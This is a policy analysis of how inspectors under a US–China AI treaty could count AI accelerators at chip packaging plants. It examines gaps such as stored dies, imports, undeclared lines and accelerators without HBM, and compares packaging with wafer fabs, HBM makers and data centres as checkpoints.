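The US certificates establish that a type of chip is weak enough to ship, but they don't include the production count a treaty would need for chips powerful enough to restrict. Foundries report quantities every quarter, but only for authorised designers. Chips for approved designers such as Nvidia and AMD are exempt. The packaging firm doesn't have to report how many packages it finished, and nobody has to reconcile dies received with packages shipped.

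The rule also relies on trust in selected companies, and a treaty between rivals couldn't. The Bureau excludes firms with Chinese headquarters because they could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. By the same reasoning, Washington wouldn't accept JCET's word for how many accelerators it had packaged, and Beijing would similarly doubt Intel's. Each government would want its own inspectors, or ones it trusted, to count the dies and watch the scrap being crushed.

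## Where a packaging count would miss accelerators

Inspectors could count every die and every reject at China's declared 2.5D lines and still miss a large share of the country's new accelerators. Half of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and may never pass through a 2.5D line. This is the largest known gap, and it breaks no rule. Imports are another large gap. Stored dies and hidden packaging lines are mainly dangerous together, because making an accelerator requires both dies and a line to package them.

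### Dies stored before packaging

Chip companies often store finished dies in a "die bank" and package them later. Huawei's is the best-documented case. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies and that Huawei had them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That is enough for a million Ascend 910Cs. Patel and colleagues' higher estimate of 2.9 million dies would make about 1.2 million 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80%. Those chips would have slightly more computing power than Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026.

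Huawei was packaging some of these dies while others were still arriving, so the stock probably never got that large. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by about June 2026.

The dies came to light when TechInsights took apart a finished Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, as Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports. The die reportedly matched chips that Sophgo, a Chinese designer, had ordered. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. By then Huawei had obtained roughly $500 million of wafers this way, according to Epoch AI.

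The next die bank could come from SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough dies for 1.175 million accelerators in 2025, but expected it to make only 805,000 because HBM was short. The dies for the other 370,000 were either stored or never made. If SMIC used a tenth of its estimated advanced capacity for 2026 to make Ascend 950 dies, it could produce about 3.6 million good ones in a year, enough for 1.4 million accelerators after packaging losses. Without trays, those dies would take up little more than a cubic metre, and satellites couldn't find them because stored dies use no power and give off no heat.

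A government could also build up stocks while an agreement was still under negotiation. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31, which is far less warning than an AI treaty would give. Samsung alone sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) relays CSIS's view that Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production.

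Packaging inspectors can deal with stored dies better than foundry inspectors, who would see only the dies made after they arrived. A stored die still has to be packaged, and if that happens on a declared line, it is counted whatever its age. The count would miss stored dies only if they were sent to an undeclared line, or if they were packaged before the agreement started and the finished accelerators were hidden. Finding those hidden accelerators would require a search for the finished chips.

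### Imported accelerators and packaging abroad

A count of chips packaged in China would miss accelerators that arrive already packaged. Even small numbers of these matter because foreign chips are much more powerful than Chinese ones. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. About 226,000 of them, less than 4%, would provide as much computing power as Huawei's entire estimated output that year.

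Legal imports are easy to add to the count. The exporter has sales records and serial numbers, and both countries have customs data. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips. Under the draft, transfers between members are normally approved and transfers to outsiders refused.

Smuggled chips and chips already in the country are the harder problem. Epoch AI has attributed 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China without tracing them to an owning company. Inspectors would have to find such chips in data centres, because no packaging plant in China ever handled them.

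A Chinese designer could also send dies to a foreign plant and bring them back as accelerators. JCET has plants in South Korea and Singapore, and Tongfu has one in Malaysia. The volume is probably small today because US export controls make such work risky for any plant that relies on American tools or customers, but it could grow if an agreement relaxed those controls. If only China and the United States made declarations, neither would cover a plant in Malaysia. Inspectors could detect the exports by comparing the wafers that leave Chinese foundries with those that reach Chinese packaging plants, unless the foundry had labelled the exported dies as ordinary processors.

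Foreign packaging can also hide memory. Patel and colleagues report that two companies supplied China with non-functional chips containing HBM, presumably so that someone could remove and reuse the stacks. A count of working accelerators would miss this memory. Patel and colleagues believe this route has closed, although other smuggling may continue. Epoch AI's model includes enough smuggled HBM for roughly 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI infers these amounts from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

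### Undeclared lines

A hidden packaging line could be small. With 25 interposers per wafer and a yield of 80%, a line processing 1,000 wafers a month could make 240,000 Ascend 950DTs a year. That line would have a sixteenth of the capacity SJ Semiconductor plans to add, yet it could use up all the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have for finished accelerators in 2026.

A 2.5D packaging line needs no leading-edge lithography and can fit inside an existing fab, where even known in-house lines would be hard to see. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs can't produce frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret, but that reasoning doesn't extend to packaging.

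*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests ways to look for secret production at chip fabs, most of which would also work for packaging. To find undeclared machines at a declared site, inspectors would compare the building with its declared layout and look for secret rooms. To find undeclared sites, they would use satellite images and suppliers' sales records, then request a visit to a specific suspect location, called a challenge inspection.

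The nuclear record suggests that inspectors would depend on outsiders for many of their leads. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq its inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Even after a tip, a packaging line would be harder to confirm than a nuclear site, because it leaves no radioactive traces and uses many of the same tools as the lines around it.

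A hidden packaging line's supplies are easier to monitor than its building. If inspectors tracked every new die from Chinese foundries and every new stack from Chinese memory makers, the line could use only stored or smuggled parts. The smuggled HBM that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would be enough for 80,000 accelerators, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s. The total could be several times higher if the government had stockpiled memory beforehand. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips, so 16 clusters of that size could hold all 80,000.

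### Converting a line for phone chips or ordinary processors

A plant could also truthfully declare a phone-chip line and later convert it to package accelerators. How long the conversion takes depends on what the line already does. A line for phone packages with fine wiring would mainly need high-power test equipment and bonders for large packages. A line for ordinary processors would need new bonding and thinning equipment, and interposers from elsewhere.

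Export controls would delay the purchase of only some tools. Epoch AI reviewed the equipment for stacking chips vertically, much of which has counterparts on a 2.5D line. It found that the machines for temporary bonding, permanent bonding, cutting and inspection were outside US export controls. Tools for filling through-silicon vias with metal are controlled. Etching tools are controlled if they come from the American company Lam Research, but not if they come from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Patel and colleagues add that older bonders can replace restricted ones for making HBM, though they are slower and add a little cost.

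Orders for bonders might give some warning. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. But Besi's figures don't separate accelerators from other uses, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonder in March 2026. Stockpiled machines would give no warning when the conversion began. The Chinese memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected US restrictions, according to Patel and colleagues.

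The known timetables are for new plants and new processes, so they are upper limits for converting an existing plant. JCET allows about two years from announcing its Shanghai plant to having the equipment in place. SJ Semiconductor was still validating early products three years after it launched its multi-die brand. An experienced company with a suitable building would skip much of this. If its bonders took six months to arrive and customers needed another six to qualify the process (both assumptions), the conversion would take a year. If the tools were already in storage, it might take only a few months.

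Qualification is also partly a commercial requirement. Customers test packages for months because they don't want failures in the field, but a government in a hurry could accept more failures. Scarce memory limits how many it could accept, since enough HBM for 240,000 accelerators at a yield of 80% would make only 150,000 at 50%.

The difference between phone lines and accelerator lines will probably shrink. Huawei plans to stack processor dies by bonding copper directly to copper, in its phone chips from 2026 and in its Ascend accelerators from 2030. Today a phone line would be poorly suited to stacking accelerators this way. Epoch AI calculates that if the plant didn't test the dies first, about half of two-layer stacks would work with a 137 mm² phone die, but only about 12% would work with 400 mm² dies, the size in the Ascend 950. But Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so its suppliers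 will get a lot of practice before 2030.

Inspectors would therefore also need to visit large phone-chip lines, perhaps every three months, to look for new bonders and any HBM. These visits could be brief. A plant with stored tools could still convert a line and start production between visits.

### Accelerators that need no 2.5D packaging

The Ascend 950PR is the main accelerator that a packaging count could miss. It makes up half of Huawei's estimated units for 2026 and about 43% of their computing power. A count limited to packages with HBM would probably miss it, because it probably uses none. A count of all 2.5D packages would include it if its two processor dies share an interposer or a bridge, which isn't established.

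Other designs use no interposer. Epoch AI compares the 950PR to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has one large processor die on an ordinary substrate, with graphics memory on the circuit board around it. Any plant that packages large server processors could probably assemble something similar.

The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, so Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's input. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published plans that later Ascends will use slower memory, but notes that a severe shortage could change those plans. An agreement that counted only HBM packages would give Huawei another reason to switch to slower memory.

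The best evidence of such designs would come from the foundry, because it makes their processor dies regardless of what memory they use. The data-centre register in the draft treaty would also help, since it covers any cluster with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. A cluster would need 32 Ascend 950PRs to exceed the computing limit, but only 11 to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 GB.

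Gaming cards would remain a problem. They have similar packaging, and many individuals own them. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances could let people pool them for a large training run. They could all be counted at packaging plants, but controlling where they went afterwards would intrude on ordinary buyers.

### Accelerators recorded as other products

A plant could count its packages correctly but falsely record an accelerator as a network chip or a supercomputer processor, since both can also use HBM and an interposer. The draft treaty gives plants a reason to do this, because it leaves trade in non-AI chips between members unrestricted.

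Crude fraud of this kind would be fairly easy to expose at the packaging plant. If a plant claimed to have made 50,000 network chips, inspectors could X-ray a random sample and compare the die sizes and memory with the declared design. They could also ask the supposed customer to show where the chips went.

False labels are harder to detect earlier in the supply chain. TSMC presumably recorded the Sophgo wafers as Sophgo's, and its production total could have been accurate. An inspector at the foundry would have had to ask what product Sophgo was making and then find that product.

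Some chips would be hard to classify even with honest records. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and their definition may include hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. A processor designed for weather forecasting might qualify. The annex would have to settle such cases by measurable features, because inspectors can't verify what a designer intended.

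### Packaging compared with other checkpoints

The number of sites in the table is worldwide unless it names Chinese companies.

| Checkpoint | Number of sites | Ease of concealment | Closeness to the finished accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fab | Fewer than 20 make cutting-edge AI chips; number in China not established | Hardest to hide | Distant: many dies fail, and a design may use several |
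| HBM maker | Three leading foreign firms; CXMT and XMC in China | Memory fabs are hard to hide, stacking lines much easier | One component, which some accelerators don't use |
| Packaging plant | SJ Semiconductor's site and probably JCET's in Jiangyin; in-house lines unknown | Fairly easy inside an existing fab | The finished unit |
| Data centre | Tens of thousands, of which a small share have AI chips | Hard above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, uncertain at 1,000, easy below 100 | The finished unit, in use |

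The figures for fabs and data centres come from Scher and Thiergart, and the sizes in the last row come from Scher and colleagues. The number of Chinese HBM sites may rise. Epoch AI expects at least two more memory makers, JHICC and SwaySure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. JCET and Tongfu are also building stacking lines for CXMT's memory.

The next table shows what each additional checkpoint would contribute if inspectors already counted accelerators with HBM at declared packaging plants.

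| Gap | Adding wafer fabs in China | Adding HBM makers in China | Adding data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies stored before the agreement | No help | Limits how many can get new memory | Finds them in large clusters |
| Dies stored during the agreement | Closes it | Limits how many can get new memory | Finds them in large clusters |
| Imported accelerators | No help | No help | Finds them in large clusters |
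| Chinese dies packaged abroad | Closes it if inspectors follow exported wafers | Little help | Finds them in large clusters |
| Undeclared lines | Closes it for new dies | Closes it for new memory | Finds their output in large clusters |
| Accelerators without HBM | Shows the number of dies | No help | Finds them in large clusters |
| False product records | Die size gives a check | Number of stacks gives a check | Inspectors can examine the chip in use |

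A fab check would close more of the gaps in a packaging count's coverage of domestic production than an HBM check would. But the HBM check currently gives the tighter limit on accelerators that use HBM, because HBM is scarcer than dies. Neither check helps with imports, so an agreement would need the data-centre register in any case.

### Main checkpoint or cross-check

The case for making packaging the main checkpoint rests on Huawei's production in 2025. Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators that year, according to Epoch AI, largely with dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Inspectors at SMIC and CXMT would have missed most of those parts, but inspectors at the packaging plants that Huawei used would have seen the accelerators, wherever the parts came from and however long they had been stored. Packaging is also the last stage before the chips disperse to many more sites.

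However, those foreign stocks are running out. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of them in 2026, after which most of its dies and memory would have to come from Chinese plants that inspectors could monitor directly. The argument would be strong again if China built up a new stock before an agreement.

The 950PR is an argument for using packaging only as a cross-check. If a count limited to HBM packages misses half of the largest producer's units without anyone breaking a rule, it can't be the main measure of production. Every accelerator needs advanced processor dies, whatever its memory or package, and the fabs that make them are harder to hide than packaging lines. Spare packaging capacity also makes declared capacity a weak limit on output. Packaging methods change quickly, so negotiators would have to keep redefining which lines count.

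The most promising response is to choose which packages to count by how many transistors they contain, as the US export rule does, instead of by whether they contain HBM. This would cover the 950PR and cards like the RTX Pro 6000, but inspectors would have to visit many more plants and check many more exemptions. Counting at fabs wouldn't avoid that work, because someone would still have to establish which dies became accelerators.

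Under the narrower definition, the case for using packaging counts as a cross-check is stronger in 2026. The wider definition could make packaging a main checkpoint for new domestic production, provided inspectors also tracked dies from the fab. Without that tracking, a single undeclared line could supply tens of thousands of accelerators a year that no packaging count would include.
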